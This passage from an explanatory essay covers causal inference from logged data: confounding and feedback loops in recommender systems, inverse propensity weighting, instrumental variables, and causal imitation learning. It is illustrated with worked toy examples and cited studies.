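Dividing the work between teams can have the same effect. One team's model may predict whether a user will click on a product, and another's whether someone who clicks will buy it. If the system multiplies the two predictions to choose what to show, its choices depend on the inputs to both models. Each model is then trained on recommendations that depended partly on inputs it doesn't have.

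These cases are simulations and arguments, not measurements from a working system. The word "pervasive" in the paper's title is therefore supported by how common such practices are, not by evidence of how much harm they do. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, and it could operate in many parts of a large platform. According to *KuaiRand* (2022), which describes a public dataset from Kuaishou, the app recommended videos in 15 settings, each with its own policy. A model trained on entries from all 15, with no label for the setting, would lack information about one of the reasons each video was recommended.

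Engineers can correct the error if their records still contain the missing input. The Day 2 log still contains the restaurant's questionnaire answers, so the back-door adjustment recovers the correct figures of 0.55 and 0.70, even for an app that won't use taste in future. Merkov and colleagues admit that practitioners find this unattractive because it requires building the larger model they were trying to avoid.

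No such repair exists for choices that people make outside the system's control. Smirnova cites studies in which up to 30% of interactions came from recommendations, so at least 70% came from people's own browsing and searching. Someone who buys a tent often buys a sleeping bag next, but might have done so without a recommendation. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring a recommendation's effect as the difference between how often people take an item when it is recommended and when it isn't. They base the second rate on choices that people made unprompted. But people who look for an item usually have their own reasons for wanting it, so the two groups aren't comparable.

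Selection by the user remains even with complete records of what the app showed and why, because the records don't include a diner's reasons for ordering the curry.

### How recommendations shape the next log

The simplest feedback loop can arise even when the options are equally good. Suppose two equally good dishes have 51 and 49 orders, and an app offers 90% of its users whichever dish has more orders and offers the rest the other dish. After 100 further orders, the totals are 141 and 59. A model trained on these orders would predict that people strongly prefer the first dish, and recommending that dish more often would produce more orders that appear to confirm the prediction. A record of which dish each user was offered would show that people took both dishes equally often when offered them.

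In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated such loops with 100 artificial users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item. Users knew fairly well what they liked, but items lower in the list appealed to them less, and an item in tenth place kept only 16% of its appeal.

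The researchers compared several common types of recommender with an ideal one based on every user's actual tastes. They measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each chosen ten films, five of them the same, the result is 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the researchers checked whether users overlapped more than they did under the ideal recommender.

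When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders retrained at every step, all except the one that recommended at random made users' choices more alike than their tastes justified. This excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users valued the items they chose. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

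This shows that retraining can cause the problem, but a simulation of 100 people with fixed tastes can't show how strong the effect is on a real platform. Evidence from companies is mixed. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test at Kuaishou in which people spent more time in the app, but views of new videos without a track record fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in a lighter version. Videos that few people see generate little data for training the next model, so repeated retraining could make such a fall worse. But the test compared two systems at one time, so it doesn't show what happened after further retraining.

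*Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports another live test, on the Chinese wholesale marketplace 1688. A generative recommender showed rarely seen products more often than its predecessor, and people clicked on a larger share of the ones they saw. A recommender trained on its platform's log therefore doesn't have to concentrate attention on what is already popular.

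### When acting on a false pattern weakens it

Feedback can also correct a mistake. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2025) analyses people who learn from records of others' choices and whose own choices are then added to those records. In its main example, parents want to know whether chess improves their children's maths. Chess has no effect, but the children who like it are exactly the ones who are good at maths.

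Suppose 20 children in 100 like chess, and at first only they play it. All 20 are good at maths and none of the others are, so parents wrongly conclude that chess improves maths and make every child play. Doing well at maths is worth 1 point, and playing chess unwillingly takes away 0.5 points. The other 80 children now play unwillingly and do no better at maths, so the average loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points per child.

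Once reluctant children play too, however, chess players are no longer all good at maths. Write $\gamma$ for the share of children who like chess and $\alpha$ for the share of the others whose parents make them play. The apparent benefit of chess is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

Parents stop adding reluctant players when this apparent benefit falls to 0.5, the cost, which happens at $\alpha = 0.25$. At that point 20 of the 80 reluctant children play, and half of the 40 players are good at maths. The average loss is only 0.1 points. More generally, for a cost $\theta$ larger than $\gamma$, the loss settles at $\gamma(1-\theta)$.

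The loop in Spiegler's example corrects a false belief because parents see results, and each reluctant child who plays chess and stays bad at maths is evidence against chess. The loop between the two dishes strengthened a false belief because each order for the dish that the app promoted counted as evidence in that dish's favour. A recommender that learns from satisfaction is in a position more like the parents', which is why the app corrected itself on Day 4 and version A kept abandoning the spicy dish during the A/B test.

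This protection is weaker when people look at different parts of the evidence. Spiegler describes firms considering a costly and useless measure. Half listen to a financial analyst and half to a technical analyst, and each firm adopts the measure when its analyst's factor is favourable. The two factors are independent, and a firm makes a profit only when both are favourable.

Among 100 firms with sound finances, for example, the 50 led by financial analysts all adopt the measure, and so do the 25 technically led firms with good technology. Of these 75 firms, 50 have good technology and make a profit. The 25 firms that don't adopt the measure make no profit. The measure therefore seems to raise the chance of a profit from 0 to 67% to a financial analyst who compares only firms with sound finances. Technical analysts are misled in the same way, so neither group has a reason to change its mind.

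Spiegler proves that the worst possible loss depends on whether the sets of facts that people take into account are nested, meaning that of any two people, one takes into account everything the other does. If the outcome depends only on taste, as in the chess example, the average loss with nested sets is at most $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.16 when 20% of children like chess. If the sets aren't nested, the limit is the larger of $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, which is 0.8 in the same example. These are worst cases in a theoretical model where behaviour has settled down, and he doesn't test them on data. They suggest that two teams whose models use different inputs may be harder to protect from each other than two versions of a model where one has an extra input.

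### Offline results and live tests

A live test avoids the problem of hidden reasons, because the company assigns people to recommenders at random and sees what they do. Offline tests use held-out entries from a log, and Chaney and colleagues warn that this favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. If a new model proposes a song that a user would love but that the old system never played, the test counts it as a mistake. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes research that used a dataset in which users had seen random items and found a strong correlation between the recommender that had collected the feedback and new models trained or tested on that feedback.

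Tencent's results for BARGE show how much gains can differ between offline and live tests. Offline, BARGE's first five proposals included the logged item 10.2% more often than those of Tencent's own version of OneRec in one setting, and 16.9% more often in another. They included it 36% and 68% more often than those of the best model already in service. In a two-week live test, the click rate rose by 0.60% and total reading time by 1.70%.

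Most of this gap doesn't show that the offline test was wrong. Other models still choose which of BARGE's proposals users see, which dilutes its effect, and a 36% better hit rate needn't make people read 36% more. Tencent also tested a second model, HiGR, which was 15.9% better than OneRec at recovering the items that the old system had displayed, a measure that partly rewards imitation of that system. HiGR was 21.3% better at recovering items that users had responded to well. In a live test, its largest gain in average watch time was 1.22%.

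*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) provides stronger evidence that offline scores can mislead. One version of the model improved some of the scores from a reward model, which estimates how good each recommendation is, but didn't significantly change users' behaviour in a live test. Another version produced significant gains in a live test. The two tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so they don't show how much better the second version was.

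Some other live results are also close to zero. In *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026), all the changes were gains of between 0.01% and 0.66%, and the largest was only borderline significant. *Gryphon* (2026) describes a music recommender that replaced more than 15 separate candidate sources with one generative model. Listening time rose by 0.25%, which was not significant, although the share of active users rose by 0.43% and people left 1.3% fewer tracks unfinished. Matching a heavily tuned system with a much simpler one is an achievement, even though the effects on listeners were small.

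Online shops report larger gains. *UniRec* (2026) reports that orders rose by 4.76% and the value of sales by 5.60% on the shopping platform Shopee. On 1688, the new recommender raised the value of sales by 25.3% compared with a traditional system, but by only 3.4% compared with an existing generative one (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%). The size of a gain depends heavily on what the new system replaces. Companies also choose which tests to publish, and more clicks or sales don't show that people got what they would want on reflection.

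Short live tests can miss the effects of feedback too. BARGE's test covered only 6% of traffic, so the models that ranked its proposals had learned from logs in which many of those items rarely appeared. Tencent then gave BARGE to nearly everyone, keeping a small comparison group without it, and the gains in click rate and reading time grew. One plausible explanation in *TGR* is that responses to the newly shown items entered the training data, so the ranking models stopped underrating them. The longer period also made the estimates more precise, so the early figures may have been low by chance.

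## What must be added to a record before it can support advice

A live test can measure the effect of a recommendation because the company knows the probability of showing each user each option. An ordinary log can support some of the same measurements if the system stores that probability with every entry.

### Recording the probability of each choice

The app described earlier asked diners about their taste. On Day 2 it served each diner the dish that suited her, except that one time in five it picked between the two dishes at random. Each diner therefore had a 0.9 chance of getting the suitable dish and a 0.1 chance of getting the other. When the engineers later dropped the questionnaire, the ranking of dishes they got from the log was wrong. They could have prevented this by storing with each order the probability, 0.9 or 0.1, that the app would serve the dish it did.

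| Diners | Dish | Orders | Probability of serving it | Satisfied | Satisfied ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love spice | spicy | 450 | 0.9 | 405 | 450 |
| Love spice | mild | 50 | 0.1 | 30 | 300 |
| Don't love spice | spicy | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Don't love spice | mild | 450 | 0.9 | 360 | 400 |

The last column adds up to 550 for the spicy dish and 700 for the mild one. Dividing by the 1,000 diners gives 0.55 and 0.70, which are the correct figures for a stranger. The calculation needs only the probability and result of each order, so it still works without the taste column.

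This is inverse propensity weighting. An order that had a one in ten chance of happening counts ten times, because it stands in for nine similar diners who got the other dish. Suppose there are $N$ people, $Y_i$ is the outcome person $i$ would have with the option, $p_i$ is that person's propensity to get it, and $O$ is the set of people who did get it. The estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in O} \frac{Y_i}{p_i}$$

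Person $i$ enters the sum with probability $p_i$ and then contributes $Y_i/p_i$, so their expected contribution is $p_i \times Y_i/p_i = Y_i$. So on average the estimate equals the mean outcome if everyone got the option.

The back-door adjustment gives the same result but needs the questionnaire answers. Weighting also suits advice that people can decline, because if $p_i$ is the probability that the app recommended a dish, weighting estimates the effect of recommending it.

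*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to recommenders. It begins with an imaginary audience in which half the viewers give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, while the other half do the opposite. People mostly rate the films they like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they rate half of the films they love and one in twenty of those they hate. A model that predicts five stars for everything is off by an average of 2 stars across all the films, but by only 0.36 stars on the logged ratings. A better model, which is right about the hated films and one star off on the loved ones, is off by an average of 0.5 stars across all the films and 0.91 on the logged ratings. The worse model therefore looks better on the log. Weighting the logged ratings recovers the true errors of 2 and 0.5.

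The same reversal appeared in a more realistic test. A table of film ratings was filled in completely, and then 5% of it was revealed, mostly high ratings. One set of predictions had five stars in some places where the true rating was one, and another had five stars in the same number of places where the true rating was four.

| Predictions | True average error | Estimate from the logged ratings | Weighted estimate |
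|---|---|---|---|
| Some 1s changed to 5s | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some 4s changed to 5s | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The researchers chose the propensities in that test, but with real ratings they had to estimate them. For the LaunchCast songs, they used 5% of the random ratings (about 2,700) to estimate how the chance that a listener rates a song depends on the number of stars the listener would give it. Using these estimates to weight the training ratings reduced a standard model's average error on the other random ratings from 1.15 to 0.81 stars.

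They also asked 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted in a mock shop, then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. This time they estimated the propensities from recorded facts, such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat, without using any random ratings. The error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. The two datasets differ in many ways, but we would expect this result if the record leaves out most of people's reasons for looking at a coat.

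Weighting can fail completely when the reasons for people's choices are hidden. If diners choose for themselves, nobody knows the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An analyst without the column for taste sees only that half of all diners ordered the spicy dish, and so uses 0.5 for everyone. The result is 415/0.5/1,000 = 0.83, the same misleading figure as in the raw log.

Weighting also fails if some propensities are zero. Suppose the app never served the spicy dish to people who don't love spice. The log would then contain 500 spicy orders, each with probability 1, and 450 of them would have satisfied the diner. The formula gives 450/1,000 = 0.45, as if everyone in the missing group would have been dissatisfied. The version that Komorowski and colleagues used for the AI Clinician divides by the total weight instead of by $N$, and gives 0.90. The true figure is 0.55, which can't be calculated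 from this log.

### A small share of random recommendations

A system that sometimes picks at random makes every propensity known and greater than zero, but some people get worse recommendations. If the restaurant's app always served the suitable dish, 85% of diners would be satisfied. Picking at random one time in five would lower this to 80.5%, and one time in fifty to 84.55%.

Less randomness makes the estimates noisier. With 1,000 orders, the weighted estimate for the spicy dish has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points in an app that picks at random one time in five, and 10 points in an app that does so one time in fifty. The second app needs about 8,500 orders to be as precise as the first. The random picks then leave a similar number of extra diners dissatisfied, roughly 45 in the first app and 38 in the second. A platform with millions of users can therefore pick at random so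 rarely that few of them would notice.

The random sample can also be much smaller than the log it corrects, as the LaunchCast ratings showed.

Randomising is harder when there are many options. If a recommender picks at random from 10,000 items 2% of the time, an unpopular item may have only a two in a million chance of appearing. Engineers could randomise within a short list of plausible items, but the log would then support comparisons only between items on the list. In medicine, randomising is acceptable only when doctors don't know which treatment is better. They may not know this for some fluid doses in sepsis, but they do know not to send home asthmatic patients who have pneumonia.

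Randomising also doesn't show what each diner knows about herself, so a waiter who learned only the two averages would still do worse than diners who choose for themselves.

### Using variation that nobody planned

Nearly random variation sometimes occurs naturally and can serve as an instrument, which is something that changes the supposed cause, has no connection with the confounder, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Knecht and colleagues used the doctor on shift as an instrument. In a series of decisions, the past can sometimes serve as one too.

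*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy et al., 2022) describes a pilot who flies a drone in persistent wind. The log records the drone's position and its movements, which combine the pilot's steering with the push of the wind. An imitator needs to learn only the steering.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Let $s_t$ be the drone's distance in metres to the right of its course at step $t$, and $a_t$ its recorded movement. The pilot always steers back half the distance, and each gust $u_t$ pushes the drone for two steps:

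$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1} \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$$

If the gusts are independent with a variance of 1, a standard regression of movement on position gives a slope of −0.25 instead of −0.5. The drone is often to the right because a gust has just pushed it there, and the same gust is still pushing it right. The pilot therefore seems to correct her course only half as much as she does. An imitator that made only these smaller corrections in the same wind would typically be 2.8 metres off course, compared with 2 metres for the pilot.

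The previous position, $s_{t-1}$, can serve as an instrument. It affects the present position, but none of the gusts in $a_t$ had begun to affect the drone's position by then. The slope is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_t, s_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t, s_{t-1})} = \frac{-1.5}{3} = -0.5$$

which is the pilot's actual rule. Swamy and colleagues extend this to curved relationships, with one method that uses a simulator and another that needs only the log. Both compared well with plain imitation on simulated control tasks. They assume that the noise is simply added to the expert's action. Without some such assumption, the data can only put upper and lower limits on the rule.

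The instrument also has to come from far enough back. If each gust lasted three steps, using $s_{t-1}$ would give a slope of −0.34, and only $s_{t-2}$ or an earlier position would give −0.5. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, found that the earlier methods got much worse when the noise lasted longer in a simulation. They propose choosing the past state with a test that subtracts the estimated rule from the recorded actions and checks whether the remainder is independent of the candidate instrument. The test can't detect a bad instrument if all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed. In the drone example with normally distributed gusts, someone would therefore have to know how long gusts last to choose the instrument.

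The pilot doesn't respond to the gusts in this example, so removing them reveals her intentions. Removing noise doesn't help an imitator that lacks facts the expert did respond to, such as a diner's taste. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* addresses both problems at once. In its airline example, the staff who set fares know about seasonal demand, which the log omits. Changes in operating costs add noise that is unknown even to the staff. The method uses older history as an instrument to remove the noise, and the full history to guess at demand.

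The guarantee shows how much this can achieve. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total reward over $T$ steps, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the imitator's. Then

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in fitting the data, $\nu$ is larger for weaker instruments, and $c$ depends on the noise. The term $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. Over ten steps, a $\delta$ of 0.05 adds 10 to the possible loss, which is the entire reward available if the reward per step is at most 1.

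In the simulated airline, the new method performed closest to the expert, and plain imitation did about as badly as random pricing. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method did little better than one that ignored seasonal demand, because history that old contained little information about current demand. The paper warns that the method doesn't suit every setting, especially healthcare, where hidden factors rarely just add noise to the treatment.

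### When imitation can work at all

All these remedies rely on assumptions about what causes what. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, ask which assumptions guarantee that an imitator can match an expert's results. In their example, traffic footage filmed from above shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the brake lights that drivers respond to. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always makes the right move, and the light is equally likely to be on or off in any recorded situation. An imitator that exactly reproduces the driver's recorded behaviour is therefore right only half the time.

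Their test uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. We remove the arrows that lead out of the action and look for a set of recorded facts $z$ that makes the action and the outcome independent in the remaining diagram. This means that once we know $z$, the expert's other reasons for acting must not help predict the outcome. If such a set exists, copying $P(\text{action} \mid z)$ gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's. If none exists, no policy calculated from the log gives that distribution in every case that fits the diagram. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* extends the test to series of decisions.

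Hidden reasons aren't always harmful by this test. If a diner chose her dish by tossing a coin and nobody recorded the toss, the imitator would lose nothing, because the coin doesn't otherwise affect whether she enjoys her meal. The log also doesn't need to record outcomes, because an imitator can match an expert without anyone knowing how good the expert's results are, though it will match a bad expert equally well.

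An imitator can do better by ignoring part of the record. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot that walks through a maze in the wind. The expert could sense which way the robot was facing, but the imitators instead got a compass whose reading depended on both the robot's direction and the wind. They gave some imitators every recorded variable, and used the causal diagram to exclude the compass from the others' inputs.

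| Maze | Expert | Best imitator without the compass | Best imitator with the compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 0% |
| Large | 55.9% | 58.9% | 0% |

The figures show how often the robot reached its goal after the wind pattern changed. Before the change, imitators with the compass scored about as well as those without it, and sometimes better, because the compass helped them predict what the expert would do. Testing under the original conditions therefore did not reveal the problem.

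The researchers built this environment so that the compass would mislead, which makes the 0% less surprising. The gap was smaller in similar mazes with a simulated humanoid and ground tremors. In the large one, plain imitation with the misleading sensor succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 7% for the expert and 8% for the best imitators that didn't use the sensor. The methods also need someone to supply the diagram, and the most successful ones practised in the simulator as well as learning from the expert's records. The imitators couldn't sense the robot's direction, so the strict condition for matching the expert didn't hold, but the results show that a good approximation was still possible.

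### What a log can establish without the missing facts

If the conditions fail, the log can still give a range. In the first restaurant log, 415 of the 1,000 diners ordered the spicy dish and were satisfied, and 500 ordered the mild one. The log doesn't show how many of those 500 would have liked the spicy dish, but the number must lie between 0 and 500. So

$$0.415 \le P(\text{satisfied} \mid do(\text{spicy})) \le 0.915$$

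and the same reasoning puts the mild dish between 0.39 and 0.89. The correct values of 0.55 and 0.70 fall inside these ranges, but the ranges are far too wide to show which dish is better. More orders wouldn't narrow them, because their width is the share of people who chose something else. With only two options, ranges calculated this way can never show that one is better, however one-sided the log looks.

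The ranges can be more useful under a modest assumption, that the people who chose each dish were, on average, at least as satisfied as they would have been with the other one. Serving either dish to everyone then can't satisfy more than the 80.5% who were satisfied with their own choices. A waiter with no other information should therefore not overrule his customers, though he still can't tell which dish is better. Zhang and colleagues show that when the diagram alone fails their test, the actual numbers in a log can sometimes still make imitation possible.

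### Asking the expert during training

An expert who is still available can supply what the log lacks. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which a model acts and the expert says what she would have done in its place. With the five-armed bandit, it works like this:

1. The trainer picks the best arm at random and tells the expert, but not the model.
2. The model predicts which arm the expert would pick, samples an arm from its prediction, and plays it.
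3. The expert names the arm she would have picked. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to her arm, not on the arm it played.
4. The trainer discards her answer, so that it doesn't become part of the model's history.
5. The machine pays out or doesn't, and the model trains on this result as an ordinary prediction.
6. The model makes its next prediction from its own picks and their results.

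Suppose the model plays arm 3 and loses. Because it played without knowing the best arm, arm 3 is the best arm in only 8% of such games. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time, so she names arm 3 in about 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.1 = 14% of them. The model learns to predict 14%. A model trained on records of the expert's own games would predict 27%, because she was more likely to pick arm 3 when it was the best. With enough training, the predictions converge on the probabilities obtained by treating past actions as interventions, even though the model is never given a formula for this.

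The procedure closely resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations a learner reaches with the actions she would take. DAgger was designed to correct drift. For example, a drone that strays too close to a tree needs data on what the pilot would do there. A learner that could already predict the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger. But Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert knows something the records don't show, her answers remain necessary no matter how good the model is or how many records it has.

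Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who knows the hidden fact in every training game and answers at every step. Someone also has to carry out the model's actions, including its mistakes, at least in a simulator. A doctor who recognises severe infections at a glance could answer the questions, but no hospital would let a half-trained model treat patients. The trained model also still copies the expert as well as its information allows, including her habit of picking a worse arm 40% of the time.

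### Why a fixed log can't replace the expert

Recorded games can't fully replace a live expert. Suppose the expert's first recorded pick is arm 2, and the model, which has to predict her pick, samples arm 3. Her pick can still be used to compute the loss for this first prediction, but the game can't continue because the record doesn't include the reward arm 3 would have given.

Switching to another record that begins with arm 3 doesn't help. Arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of the games where the expert picked it first, but in only 20% of the games where the model picks it at random. It would pay out 55% of the time in the expert's records, but the correct rate for a random pick is 35%. A log that contained every possible game many times would have the same problem.

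In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from a fixed log an open problem and said it would require assumptions about the hidden facts. The game with the boxes showed that no one can tell from a log whether the hidden fact came before the action, so no method can remove that requirement entirely.

Later methods have made progress by adding assumptions. The 2025 paper with the airline example presents its framework as a generalisation of the setting of Ortega and colleagues, but its guarantee still includes a term, $\delta$, for whatever the history doesn't reveal. Its target policy also averages over expert records with the same history, including past actions, so self-delusion could plausibly return when those past actions are the imitator's own. The most successful methods that Tagor and colleagues tested don't rely on a fixed log alone. The problem therefore seems solvable in particular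 cases where the assumptions are defensible, but not in general.

The simplest remedy, where possible, is to add the hidden fact to the record later. If a laboratory result reveals the severity of an infection two days after the doctor treated the patient, an engineer can add it to the old entries. The model still wouldn't have the result when it gave advice, but the engineer could use the completed log to estimate how doctors treat each kind of patient and how those patients respond, and then train the model in a simulation based on those estimates.

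### Learning from the model's own actions

A system can also collect new records by acting. As with a recommender's choices, its own software contains everything that influenced its actions, so they carry no hidden reasons. For records of these actions, with the model's full input $h$,

$$P(o \mid a, h) = P(o \mid do(a), h)$$

The probability the model gave the action is also the action's propensity, so the system can store it without extra work. This is why training the models further on their own attempts corrected the padlock model's overconfidence and improved the tic-tac-toe model's play.

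The equation holds only if the engineers keep the whole input, a condition the apps in the Criteo simulations did not meet. The engineers also need to record who chose each action. Suppose a log of the game with two boxes contains 900 games by the expert, who always finds the prize, and 100 by the model, which finds it half the time. Without a column for the player, a model trained on this log would predict a 95% chance of a prize. With the column, it could learn that the chance is 100% for the expert and 50% for itself. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action and its intervened version as entirely different symbols, which this column does for a log.

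If the system only gives advice, its records can show the effect of recommending a dish but not the effect of eating it, because the diner's reasons for accepting the recommendation are not recorded.

### Learning to find out before acting

An imitator can sometimes learn how to handle missing facts without making its own mistakes, by learning from people who were missing the same facts. The padlock experts knew the code, so their records contained no examples of searching for it. A log of patient players who didn't know the last five digits could supply those examples. A player can try all 32 combinations in 31 flips by flipping one switch at a time in the right order.

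These players based each flip only on what they had already seen, all of which is in the log. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation works when the imitator has all the information behind the expert's action. Given enough turns, a model that learned these players' policy exactly would therefore open every padlock, even though it had never operated one during training. Similarly, records of waiters who ask about chilli before recommending a dish could teach a model to ask.

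Such a model learns how to get information, which helps only where asking questions or running experiments is acceptable. It also may not search sensibly when it faces a problem unlike those in its records.

### Asking the recipient what she would choose

The person receiving the advice often has the information missing from the record. For example, a waiter can ask a diner what she would order without his advice and use her answer as evidence of her taste. To know whether he should ever advise against her choice, he also needs to know how well the other dish would suit people who choose what she chose. He can't learn this from a log of free choices alone, but he can if he combines the log with a randomised trial.

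The trial gives the spicy dish an average of 0.55. Half of all diners would have ordered it anyway, and the log shows that 0.83 of them are satisfied. If $x$ is the figure for the diners who would have ordered the mild dish, then

$$0.55 = 0.5 \times 0.83 + 0.5\,x$$

and $x$ is 0.27. The same calculation shows that the mild dish would satisfy 0.62 of the people who would order the spicy one. Both groups do better with their own choice, so the waiter should agree with whatever the diner says. That satisfies 80.5% of them, compared with 70% if he relies on the trial alone.

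Combining the ordinary log with a randomised trial sometimes gives more useful advice. In the infection example, suppose the hospital has its log and a randomised trial of the drug, but doesn't record severity. The doctor tells the system whether she would prescribe the drug before it gives its advice.

| Doctor's own choice | Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
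| Prescribe | 340 | 21.8% | 36.5% |
| Don't prescribe | 660 | 4.5% | 8.2% |

The drug would save lives both among the patients the doctor would have treated and among those she would not, so the system should recommend it even when she leans against it. If there were only enough for 340 patients, it should go to those she would have treated, because the benefit is about four times as large in that group. Her answer about whether she would treat a patient is useful even though she doesn't have to explain it and nobody records what she noticed.

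This works only if people give the same answer they would have chosen in the log, with the same information and before hearing any advice. With more than two options, the equation no longer separates all the groups, so researchers would have to ask people for their choice before randomising them. A diner who has never tried the cuisine doesn't know which dish would suit her, so the waiter should go by the trial and recommend the mild one.
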